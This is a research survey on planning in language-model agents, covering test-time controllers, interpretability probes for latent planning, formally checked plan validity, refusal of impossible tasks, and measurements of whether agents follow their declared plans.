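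For Gemma on HLE-Verified, the controller gained 18 points over a single attempt, but combining independent attempts in one call gained the same 18 points for about the same money. Over all six rows, the controller's average lead over that method is 1.5 points. Each benchmark has only 50 problems, so even the controller's clearest win, for Gemma on LiveCodeBench, is a difference of two or three problems. Meng and Zhang make the modest claim that their controller is consistent, since it never fell more than 3.3 points behind the best method.

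Choosing well among an agent's attempts can improve results as much as controlling how it makes them. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, had three models make five independent attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. Single attempts scored about 68% on average. Letting the model pick its own best attempt raised the score to 72.3%, and using the task's tests to choose raised it to 82.0%. Since the tests accept any successful attempt, at least one of the five attempts succeeded on 82.0% of tasks, and the models submitted a correct one in roughly 88% of those cases. An agent can't normally see the tests that will grade it, but choosing with a good test of its own would recover some of the difference.

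Controllers seem to do better on open-ended tasks, where later work can improve on earlier work. *SwarmResearch* (2026) compared fixed schedules, which set how many coding agents run in parallel and for how many rounds, with a controller that directs the agents. The controller beat the best fixed schedule on four of five optimisation tasks and added only 7.7% to the output tokens. The comparison favours the fixed schedules, because in practice someone would first have to find the best one for each task. On a signal-processing task, the controller kept improving its best solution for many more rounds than the fixed schedule allowed.

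Coordination and repetition can also be combined. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divided 100 agents into ten separate teams and kept the result that a verifier scored highest. This beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 long tasks, and a single team of 100 on all four tasks where they tested one.

Repeated runs of direct control would also have been a useful comparison on ProgramBench. With GPT-5.5, direct control stopped after about 216 calls, so a limit of 1,200 calls would have allowed five complete runs. The agent could then have compared each rebuilt program's output with the original's and submitted the closest match. Until someone runs this test, it's hard to know how much of the rise from 63.7% to 71.5% required a four-stage controller.

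## Do models already plan without a separate layer?

If ordinary training already taught models to plan their thinking, a separate controller would be redundant. Reading a model's text can't settle whether training did this, because a model could plan without writing the plan down. Researchers have therefore examined internal states, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes at every token before the model produces the next one.

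Some studies use probes, which are simple formulas that predict something, such as the final answer, from a model's internal state. Others use interventions, which change the state to see whether the output changes. A probe can show that a state contains some information, but only an intervention can show that the model uses it.

People tend to call three different abilities "planning": representing a word that will come later, anticipating an answer, and selecting a way to think. A thinking plan requires the third, but most of the evidence is about the other two.

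### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers trained a second network to break the model's internal states into 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and traced the features that led to "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggests that the model had found possible rhymes before it wrote any of the second line, rather than improvising one at the last word.

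When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Adding a feature for "green" could also change the last word, but only if they added it at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with an injected word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the second network missed some, or the model doesn't always plan.

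The model and the second network are both proprietary, so later researchers turned to open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. An internal representation must cause the model to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that fit it (backward planning). Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must plan "accountant" to know that the next word is "an". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, and only the largest reliably chose "an". Removing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had chosen the wrong word.

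Results for whole lines of verse are less consistent. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models. The researchers took the average internal state for lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference to the model's state at the end of the first line. Most models then used the new rhyme about as often as they normally used the original one. To test for backward planning, they deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It often chose a word with the new rhyme, so the rest of the line must have been leading towards it. They concluded that even models with a billion weights plan their rhymes.

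In contrast, Hanna and Ameisen's couplet experiment found little evidence of planning. They could steer the larger Qwen-3 models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words a model wrote while being steered made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the words it wrote without steering. They think these models write most of the second line with little planning, detect that the line is nearly over, and then look back for the sound to rhyme with. But the two tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which could have hidden a small effect of the earlier words.

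Where researchers intervene also matters. Changing a model's state at the last word of the first line is much like changing the word itself, and a model that never planned would still rhyme with the new word, so a change at the line break is a better test. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced the state at each position with one from a poem that had a different rhyme, using models from three families with up to 70 billion weights. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the line break changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time, although this estimate comes from only five pairs of prompts. In every other model, the effect at the line break was close to zero. Maar and colleagues also found that changes at the line break worked well only in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma2 9B.

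Yet Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models too. Changing that information made no difference, because these models still relied on the rhyming word itself. Ma and Rui suggest that the information may collect at the line break because the model attends to the previous word. A successful prediction therefore doesn't show that a model is using a plan. Hanna and Ameisen give the simpler example of a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although counting requires no planning.

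In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) found no sign of a plan at the line break in four small models. In his last test, he replaced the model's entire state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the state alone. He says this limits where Anthropic's finding applies rather than refuting it, since his models were far smaller and he had to identify features by another method.

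Some models can therefore represent a future word and use it to shape the words before it. But deciding to end a line with "rabbit" is planning what to write, and a model could do that without deciding how hard to think or what to check.

### Anticipating an answer

A model's internal state might also contain its answer before it reasons. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five small models on yes-or-no questions. For each task, they fitted a probe to the model's state just before its chain of thought, using 500 questions, and tested it on 500 others. They scored the probe by how often it rated a question the model went on to answer "yes" above one the model answered "no", so guessing would score 0.5.

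The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot an anachronism | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judge social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judge a sports statement | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Check a logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did best on the tasks where reasoning added little. On logical deductions, where reasoning raised accuracy by 24 points, the probe predicted answers less well, scoring only 0.69 to 0.78 on the other four models. It seems that these models often have an answer before they start reasoning if the question doesn't require it, and work out more of the answer during reasoning if it does.

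Models sometimes change an early answer. When Cox and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with a row of dots, no more than 20% of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. When they inserted a misleading chain instead, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied the decision whether to call a tool, which matters more to agents. They used two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two sets of requests. Before the model had written any reasoning, a probe scored above 0.9 on the same kind of scale in all four combinations of model and request set. This early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning over 80% of the time. The request alone may explain some of this. In one of the two sets, the list of available tools can be empty, and a probe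 could do well on those requests just by detecting the empty list.

Both groups then added a direction (a fixed list of numbers) to the model's states to push it towards one choice. At the strongest settings, Esakkiraja and colleagues changed between 11% and 79% of tool decisions, while a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none. In one example, a user wanted to hear a song, but the only tool was a volume control. The unaltered model replied that it couldn't play the song, but with the direction added, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Cox and colleagues changed more answers with their direction than with random ones of the same size, and saw models invent facts to support the new answer, such as Lionel Messi being a basketball player. In a reasoning model, however, neither kind of direction changed many answers.

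These interventions don't show whether the model had decided on its answer before it began reasoning. Both groups derived the direction from states before the reasoning, but they kept adding it while the model reasoned and answered, and a constant push towards "yes" can change the answer at any point. Changing only the state before the reasoning would be a better test.

Other evidence suggests that the timing varies. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model's decision at four points in its chain of thought and found that it formed late. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that just before a model writes down any candidate answer, its state has to contain that candidate, whether or not the model will stick with it. In these experiments, the final answer was unpredictable sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but a probe scored 0.857 one token before.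 The paper also reports that, with a different model and task, the probe mostly did pick up the final answer.

### Estimating how much thinking a task needs

The closest thing to a thinking plan in these studies is an estimate of how long the reasoning will be. In *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. A probe predicted the number of reasoning tokens from the model's state just before the first one, with a correlation above 0.8 in a range of models.

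They also compared the model's average state on the easiest problems with its average states on four harder levels. All four differences pointed in almost the same direction and grew with difficulty. When they subtracted this direction from the model's states, the model reasoned for less time and generally became less accurate. Adding a moderate amount of it raised average accuracy on three sets of problems by 0.5 to 2.4 points, depending on the model. The direction worked by changing how likely the model was to produce the marker that ends its reasoning.

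This is better evidence of effort control than the correlation alone. A hard problem may lead to a long chain of thought because it has more steps, even if the model never sets a length in advance, so the probe may only be detecting the problem's difficulty.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured how much of this kind of prediction could come from the wording of the question. They used ordinary chat models rather than reasoning models. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics, always guessing the typical answer length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A simple statistical model that used only the prompt's length and words reduced the error to 50.5, and a probe on the model's state reduced it to 42.3. The prompt's length and words therefore accounted for about half of the probe's improvement over guessing. In a related test during generation, a probe trained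 on shuffled lengths did little better than guessing, so the probe's flexibility alone doesn't explain its success.

Merzouk and colleagues also lengthened or shortened answers by adding the probe's direction to the model's states, but they didn't compare this with adding a random direction. They avoid the word "plan" because their results don't show that the model uses the estimate when nobody alters its states.

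Even if a reasoning model sets its own effort, it may set it badly. *MetaCtrl*'s controller saved many tokens with almost no loss of accuracy, which would not have been possible if the models it steered had already been good at stopping at the right time. More training might correct this without a separate controller, but the training these models had received had not done so.

### Changing approach during the reasoning

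A model doesn't have to choose its approach in advance if it can detect that an approach is failing and switch. DeepSeek's researchers reported in 2025 that their R1-Zero model learned to do this through reinforcement learning. In one transcript, it stopped partway through a problem, wrote that this was an "aha moment" and rechecked its work.

Later studies cast doubt on this. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), by Zichen Liu and colleagues, found that the model DeepSeek started from produced such moments before the reinforcement learning. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026), by Liv d'Aliberti and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, examined over a million chains of thought and found that changes of strategy were rare, didn't become more common with training and seldom improved accuracy.

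A model may write "wait" without changing its approach. Merzouk and colleagues tested whether the word at least coincides with a change in the expected length of the answer, using a probe that estimates how many tokens remain. Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" 55 times across 45 of its 1,287 answers to school mathematics problems. The probe's estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at those points and fell by 0.7 at comparable points without the word. The model may have found more work to do, or the probe may simply have learned that "Wait" usually comes before a long passage.

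Models have some of the information they would need to switch at the right time. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that a probe on one reasoning model could predict, before the model finished writing an intermediate answer, whether that answer would be correct. But a model may not act on this information, just as the models that Cao and colleagues tested often failed to reason for longer when they were unsure.

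To show that a model selects a way to think, researchers would need to hold the task constant. Suppose a model sometimes fixes the averaging bug by reading the function from the top and sometimes by working backwards from the wrong average. A probe would have to predict which approach the model was about to take on each attempt at this bug, because a probe that predicted the approach across many different bugs might only be detecting the type of bug. The researchers would then have to change the model's state before the reasoning begins and see it switch approach while still working on the same bug. The experiments on rhymes, answers and length didn't test this, so it remains unknown whether training gives a model anything like the choice of approach that a separate planning layer would make.

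## Are the plans that models write valid?

Researchers can test an action plan far more strictly than a thinking plan. If they know what every action requires and what it changes, a program can follow the plan and find the first step that fails. They can't test a thinking plan such as "spend more effort on the diagnosis" this way, because its effects are unknown until the model has done the thinking.

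Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use the standard definition of a valid plan. A planning task has a starting state $s_0$, a set of actions and a set of goal states $G$. A function $\gamma$ gives the state that results from taking an action, and it has no value if the action is impossible in the current state. A plan $a_1,\dots,a_T$ produces the states

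$$s_t=\gamma(s_{t-1},a_t),\qquad t=1,\dots,T$$

The plan is valid if every action is applicable in the state where the agent takes it, so that all of these states exist, and the last state $s_T$ is in the goal set $G$.

Suppose a robot arm can hold one block at a time and can only lift a block with nothing on top of it. Block C is on A, block D is on B, and A and B are on the table. The goal is to have B on A. A model proposes four steps:

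| Step | Requirement | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lift C off A | The arm is empty and nothing is on C | Yes |
| 2. Put C on the table | The arm is holding C | Yes |
| 3. Pick up B | The arm is empty and nothing is on B | No, D is on B |
| 4. Put B on A | The arm is holding B and nothing is on A | The arm never gets this far |

The plan looks plausible because it clears the place where B has to go, but it does not clear B itself. The shortest valid plan has six steps because the arm also has to lift D and put it down.

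Researchers usually write planning tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, listing the requirements and effects of each action. A program called VAL can then check whether a plan is valid.

### The claim that language models can't plan

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against unaided planning by language models. Part of its evidence comes from PlanBench, a test set published in 2023 by members of the same Arizona State University group. On 600 block-stacking tasks, Claude 3 Opus, the best of six models, wrote valid plans for 59.3%, and GPT-4o for 35.5%. When the researchers gave the actions and objects misleading names, which makes no difference to a conventional planning program, no language model solved more than 4.3% of the tasks. Kambhampati and colleagues concluded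 that the models were probably retrieving plans similar to those in their training text rather than working out new ones.

They also argued that a language model can't be reasoning properly about hard questions, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. Their other argument was that models seemed unable to check their own work. When GPT-4 criticised and revised its own solutions to map-colouring puzzles, it did worse than with a single attempt, because it failed to recognise correct solutions and replaced them.

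The argument about time applies best to a model that answers immediately. A model that writes a chain of thought can use more tokens on a harder task. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this reply in a footnote, where they noted that writing a chain of thought requires changing the original prompt or training. Developers have since made this change to most leading models.

### Frontier models on formally checked tasks

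Early results after that change were mixed. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (2025) compared nine language models with a conventional planner in five domains and found that even the best models didn't plan robustly.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found much better results in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and have since added newer models. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition, gave the models no tools, and checked every plan with VAL. They also ran a version of the tasks with all the names replaced by random strings.

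| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

These tasks are also much harder than the old ones. PlanBench's block-stacking tasks have at most five blocks, while some of the new ones have hundreds. The general claim that language models can't plan unaided is therefore out of date.

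Recognising familiar puzzles doesn't seem to explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the disguised tasks. Its reasoning shows that it often identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone and never identified the other four, but it solved seven fewer tasks in each group when the names were disguised.

The totals make the model look a little better than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three conventional planners in four domains and lost to at least one of them in the other four. It solved 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, while one planner solved 34. The best conventional planners for each domain would together have solved 253 tasks, although a user would have to know which one to pick. Conventional planners also typically solve a task in seconds on a single processor core.

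Any valid plan counted as a success, however long. Corrêa and colleagues saw Gemini 3.1 Pro put all the blocks on the table and rebuild from scratch, which often wastes moves. This waste isn't inevitable, since *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 often finds the shortest plan for block-stacking tasks.

Training on planning tasks doesn't guarantee the same generality. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) describes a model trained on ten domains and tested on two new ones. Its plans mostly met the first part of the definition of validity, respecting the requirements of each action, but they often failed the second because they went in circles or wandered without reaching the goal.

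### Planning in advance and planning while acting

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested whether prompting methods and agent designs make models better planners. They wrote 50 tasks in ordinary English, ten of them impossible, and kept a PDDL version of each for checking. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning patients to hospital beds. They tested each of four models with six ways of prompting for a complete plan and three designs for an agent that acts step by step, for a total of 1,800 runs.

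The models are old. The versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are from mid-2024, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite came out about half a year later. None was trained to reason at length. The researchers chose them because the prompting methods predate such training, which teaches a model to do some of the same things by itself.

The table shows success on the 40 solvable tasks.

| Model | Plain request for a plan | Best prompting method | Best agent |
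|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% (the plain request) | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

GPT-4o scored highest with chain-of-thought prompting, which used about three times as many tokens as a plain request. Methods that used more tokens than this helped less. Having the model criticise and revise its plan took about five times the tokens of a plain request and never added more than five percentage points. A search over partial plans, scored by the model itself, took about 22 times the tokens and lowered success for three of the four models. With only 40 tasks, a difference had to be at least 25 points to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and none was that large. The gains from chain-of-thought prompting may therefore be real, but the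 study can't confirm them.

The agents' poor results are more surprising, because an agent could look up the task with four calls, write a complete plan and carry it out. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that this strategy would always match the result of a model planning in advance, provided the agent had enough calls, which it did for every successful plan they saw.

The agents committed to one action at a time, and only 7.3% of their actions followed a fresh check of the current state. Attempting an impossible action ended the run, and this accounted for 84% of the agents' failures on solvable tasks. Adding a critic, which was another call to the same model with the same information, barely changed how often this happened. It also made the agents run out of calls more often, because every rejected proposal used one up.

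Ending the run after one impossible action makes sense for a hospital but is harsh for a coding agent, which would normally see an error message and try something else. The 40% figure is weak evidence about agents that can recover from their mistakes. Newer models may also do better.

### Plans made of tool calls

Most agents work with tools and documents that nobody has described in PDDL. The *Agent Planning Benchmark*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), covers this kind of work with 4,209 cases from 22 areas, some with images or video. A language model judges each plan and labels its errors. The table gives the share of plans with each type of error for two models that had to write a complete plan in advance. A plan can have more than one type of error.

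| Error | What goes wrong | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal understanding | The plan pursues something the user didn't ask for | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| Incompleteness | The plan stops early or omits part of the task | 2.9% | 33.5% |
| Constraint violation | The plan breaks an explicit instruction or limit | 16.4% | 43.7% |
| Logic | Steps are in the wrong order or lack a prerequisite | 6.3% | 36.4% |
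| Tool use | The plan relies on a tool for something it doesn't do | 2.3% | 15.2% |
| Hallucination | The plan depends on an invented fact or result | 3.8% | 9.3% |

The judge accepted 74.5% of GPT-5's complete plans, 71.3% of Gemini 3 Pro's, 64.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 19.5% of GPT-4o's. The six open models scored between 8.4% and 22.5%. Adding irrelevant tools to a subset of the tasks lowered GPT-5's score from 77.3% to 55.4%.

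All 12 models did better when they saw the work so far and had to choose only the next one to three actions. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 80.1%. This is compatible with the finding that agents did worse while acting, because Sun and colleagues supply the earlier steps, so a model doesn't have to continue from its own mistakes. If an agent chose each action correctly 80% of the time and couldn't recover from an error, it would complete a ten-step task about 11% of the time.

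A judge's approval is also weaker evidence than a formal check, because there is no model of the tools to confirm that each step is possible. A plan that a judge rates highly may still fail. The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to expand the test cases, which might have given that model an advantage when it was tested.

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) applies formal checking to tool use. The system, CGAP, converts a catalogue of tools into PDDL by treating each tool's required inputs as preconditions and its outputs as effects. A language model turns the user's request into a list of goals, and a search program finds the shortest sequence of tool calls that achieves them. For example, if the user wants a weather forecast and the forecasting tool needs coordinates, the plan has to include an earlier call that looks up the city's coordinates.

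Shrestha and colleagues replaced the search with a language model to find out what the search contributes. The model received the same goals, actions and current state, and the system checked its plan and allowed one repair. The plan was still invalid in 23% of turns with gpt-oss-20b, 19% with Qwen3-32B and 4% with GPT-5 mini. The search ended without a plan in 11% of turns, so some of the models' failures may be on problems that had no valid plan.

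Even on tasks where the language model never produced an invalid plan, the version with search scored 9.8 points higher. On phone-settings tasks, for example, valid plans often included unnecessary steps or changed the settings in a poor order. CGAP's model of the tools is also simplified. It records that a latitude is available but not which city it belongs to, so a plan can pass the check and still omit a necessary call. With GPT-5 mini, though, search had a clear advantage on only one of five measures, so a stronger model may benefit less from it.

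### Recognising an impossible task

Some tasks have no valid plan, and a good planner should recognise them. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested models on impossible tasks, such as moving a package across a city that had no truck. The models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 runs (8.9%). Of the 22 successes when planning in advance, 13 were on the same task, in which a robot had no working gripper. The models almost always assumed that a plan existed, and they called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 runs.

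Newer models are better at refusing impossible tasks, but how much better depends on why the task is impossible. Sun and colleagues measured how often models refused four kinds of these tasks.

| Model | Contradictory requirements | Missing information | Missing tool | Missing image or video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 40% | 75% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 43% | 65% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 19% | 16% | 53% |
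| GPT-4o | 78% | 39% | 30% | 64% |

GPT-4o, which took both tests, refused 78% of the tasks with contradictory requirements but recognised at most four of the ten impossible tasks in the PDDL-based test, whichever method it used. A model can find a contradiction by reading the request, but to see that a package can't arrive, it has to consider where every available action could lead.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, offer evidence that this is a separate ability. They gave open models with up to 27 billion weights 1,040 questions about planning. Some asked whether an action was possible now or what it would change. Others asked what could ever become true from the current state, or what must happen on the way to a goal. The statistical model that best balanced accuracy and simplicity gave each language model $i$ two abilities, $\theta_{i1}$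 and $\theta_{i2}$, and each question $j$ two difficulties, $b_{j1}$ and $b_{j2}$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$p_{ij}=\sigma(\theta_{i1}-b_{j1})\,\sigma(\theta_{i2}-b_{j2})$$

where $\sigma$ converts a number into a probability. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If they are 0.95 and 0.2, the model answers correctly 19% of the time, and perfecting the first ability raises that only to 20%.

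Larger models and longer reasoning improved judgments about single actions but barely affected judgments about what is reachable. This might explain why a model can write good plans for solvable tasks and still attempt impossible ones. But Huang and colleagues didn't test the largest models, and GPT-5's refusal rates suggest that the weakness isn't permanent.

### What an external checker can repair

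Kambhampati and colleagues proposed the LLM-Modulo framework, which uses language models without trusting their plans. The model generates a plan and a set of external critics checks it. If a critic finds a fault, the model receives the criticism and tries again, until every critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out. With VAL as the critic, the framework solved 82% of block-stacking tasks within 15 rounds and 70% of delivery tasks. It solved only about 10% of disguised block-stacking tasks, because the critic relies on the model for plans and the model seldom generated anything close to a valid one.

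*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the framework on four kinds of scheduling task from two benchmarks. With the framework, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 72.9% to 88.8% on scheduling meetings in shared calendars, and from 4.4% to 25.0% on planning trips with budgets and other constraints. The checked system had up to ten attempts and the model alone had one, so part of the gain may come from trying again. The practical benefit is that the system returns nothing when every attempt fails, whereas the model alone would return a faulty plan.

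In the block example, an external checker would report that D is on B, and the model could add the two missing steps. But if the checker's description of the table left out D, the checker would approve the original plan, and the arm would still fail at step three. If the user had actually wanted A on B, the checker would approve a valid plan for the wrong arrangement. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore have people confirm the model of the world once for each domain and help complete the goal for each problem. Gundawar and colleagues found that a language model could write most of the checking code itself, which saves work but adds another possible source of mistakes.

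CGAP has the same limits. Its language model can misread the request, and the search will then find the shortest plan for the wrong goal. A later check of the result may catch the mistake, but it can't take back a message that has already been sent.

Repeated rejection of a model's plans does not show that a task is impossible, because the model may just be a poor planner. If CGAP's search explores every reachable state without finding the goal, it proves that no plan exists within CGAP's model of the tools. The task might still be possible if a tool has an undocumented feature.

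## Do agents carry out their plans?

A coding agent could write a valid plan for fixing the averaging bug, with tests before and after the patch, but then read one file, change the divisor and submit without running the tests. Most harnesses wouldn't stop it, because a plan in the prompt is only advisory.

Liu and colleagues measured how far agents depart from a plan like this one. They ran SWE-agent, a coding harness, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, using four models and eight versions of the plan. They analysed 21,120 runs, including repeats and runs on a second, harder set of issues.

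### Scoring a run against its plan

The standard plan has four phases: navigation (finding and reading the relevant code), reproduction (writing a test that fails because of the bug), patching and validation. A program sorts the actions in each run into phases and calculates three fractions. Coverage, $C$, is the share of the plan's phases that appear in the run at least once. Order, $O$, is the largest number of phases whose first appearances follow the planned order, divided by the number of phases in the plan. Fidelity, $F$, is the number of phases in the plan divided by that number plus the number of other phases the agent added. The compliance score is

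$$\text{compliance}=(C\times O\times F)^{1/3}$$

The agent that reads a file, changes the divisor and submits has skipped two of the four phases. Its coverage is 0.5, its order is 0.5 and its fidelity is 1, so its score is the cube root of 0.25, or about 0.63.

| Run | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate, patch | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Reproduce, navigate, patch, validate | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
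| All four phases in order, plus the project's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |

A skipped phase lowers both coverage and order, so it reduces the score more than a phase done at the wrong time. Running the project's existing tests also lowers the score, although Liu and colleagues consider it good practice. The score doesn't measure quality, so one useless test counts as a full reproduction phase.

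With the standard plan, compliance was nearly the same in successful and failed runs.

| Model | Issues resolved | Compliance when resolved | Compliance when unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.3% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.4% | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.4% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Devstral-small | 64.8% | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The difference was statistically significant only for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5 mini often skipped the failing test on easy issues, where the report tends to show where the fault is. On hard issues, its compliance averaged 0.83 when it succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. That gap doesn't show that following the plan helped. An agent that gets stuck while looking for the bug never reaches validation, so its low compliance would be a result of failing rather than the cause.

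### What happens when the plan changes

Liu and colleagues got better evidence by changing the plan while keeping the issues and models the same.

| Change to the standard plan | Effect on the number of issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Remove the plan | Fell for all four models, only slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
| Leave out reproduction | Fell for all four models, most for DeepSeek-R1 |
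| Leave out validation | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini and slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Run existing tests at the start and end | Little change for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, a larger fall for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Add a final summary of changes | Little change, except for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Patch before reproducing the bug | Rose from 191 to 196 for DeepSeek-V3, fell for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small |
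| Repeat the plan every five steps | Rose for all four models |

They conclude that a poor plan does more harm than no plan. One reason is that an incomplete plan can make an agent less likely to take a useful step it would otherwise take. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 are misleading, though. The model wrote its tool calls in the wrong format on 349 issues when the plan left out reproduction, and on 413 when the plan only added a summary at the end. This led to repeated errors that ended the run. These failures show that small changes to the prompt could break the model's interaction with the harness, but they are weak evidence of whether the model follows plans.

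The small differences may be noise. In three identical runs with the standard plan, DeepSeek-V3 got the same result each time on only 323 of the 500 issues. When Liu and colleagues looked only at issues with consistent results, patching first no longer improved performance.

The benefit of reminders did hold up in that check. Liu and colleagues think that repeating the plan brings the agent back to the task. But compliance rose by only 0.02 for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small. In DeepSeek-R1's failed runs, it was 0.42 with reminders and 0.72 without them, although Liu and colleagues describe that model's compliance as similar. The reminders may have helped in a way that the score doesn't measure, such as by keeping the agent out of irrelevant directories.

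### Plans that agents write themselves

Liu and colleagues tested plans written by developers. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested plans that the agent writes itself. The model first chooses one of four planning modes:

- **Predefined:** write a complete plan and follow it without changes.
- **Sequential:** carry out one step at a time and revise the rest of the plan after each.
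- **Hierarchical:** split the task into subgoals and assign them to workers.
- **Search:** write several plans, carry out each one separately, and have a judge pick the best result.

The model then writes a plan of that type, which goes into the prompt of an ordinary ReAct agent. A program checks whether the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, allowing extra actions in between. The table gives the share of runs that passed.

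| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (code) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena (websites) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 22–45% for three of the four benchmarks, which leaves out Gemma's 12.1% on coding. Oota and colleagues attribute the higher figures on WebArena to short plans, but in their table those plans are about as long as, or longer than, the plans for Mind2Web and SWE-bench.

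The exact percentages are uncertain because it is hard to judge whether a run kept to its plan. Two people checked 100 of the household runs, and their agreement was only 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The program agreed with each of them about as much as they agreed with each other (0.31 and 0.34).

Agents were less likely to keep to longer plans. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of those with eight or more. Some decline is inevitable because one missed step fails the check. An agent that carried out each step 80% of the time would complete 41% of four-step plans and 21% of seven-step plans. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's results are close to this, but the other two models did worse on longer plans than a constant chance of missing each step would predict.

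Having a plan in the prompt didn't reliably improve results either. Across the four benchmarks and three models, the agent succeeded more often with its own plan than with no plan in six of the 12 comparisons and less often in the other six.

### Enforcing the plan

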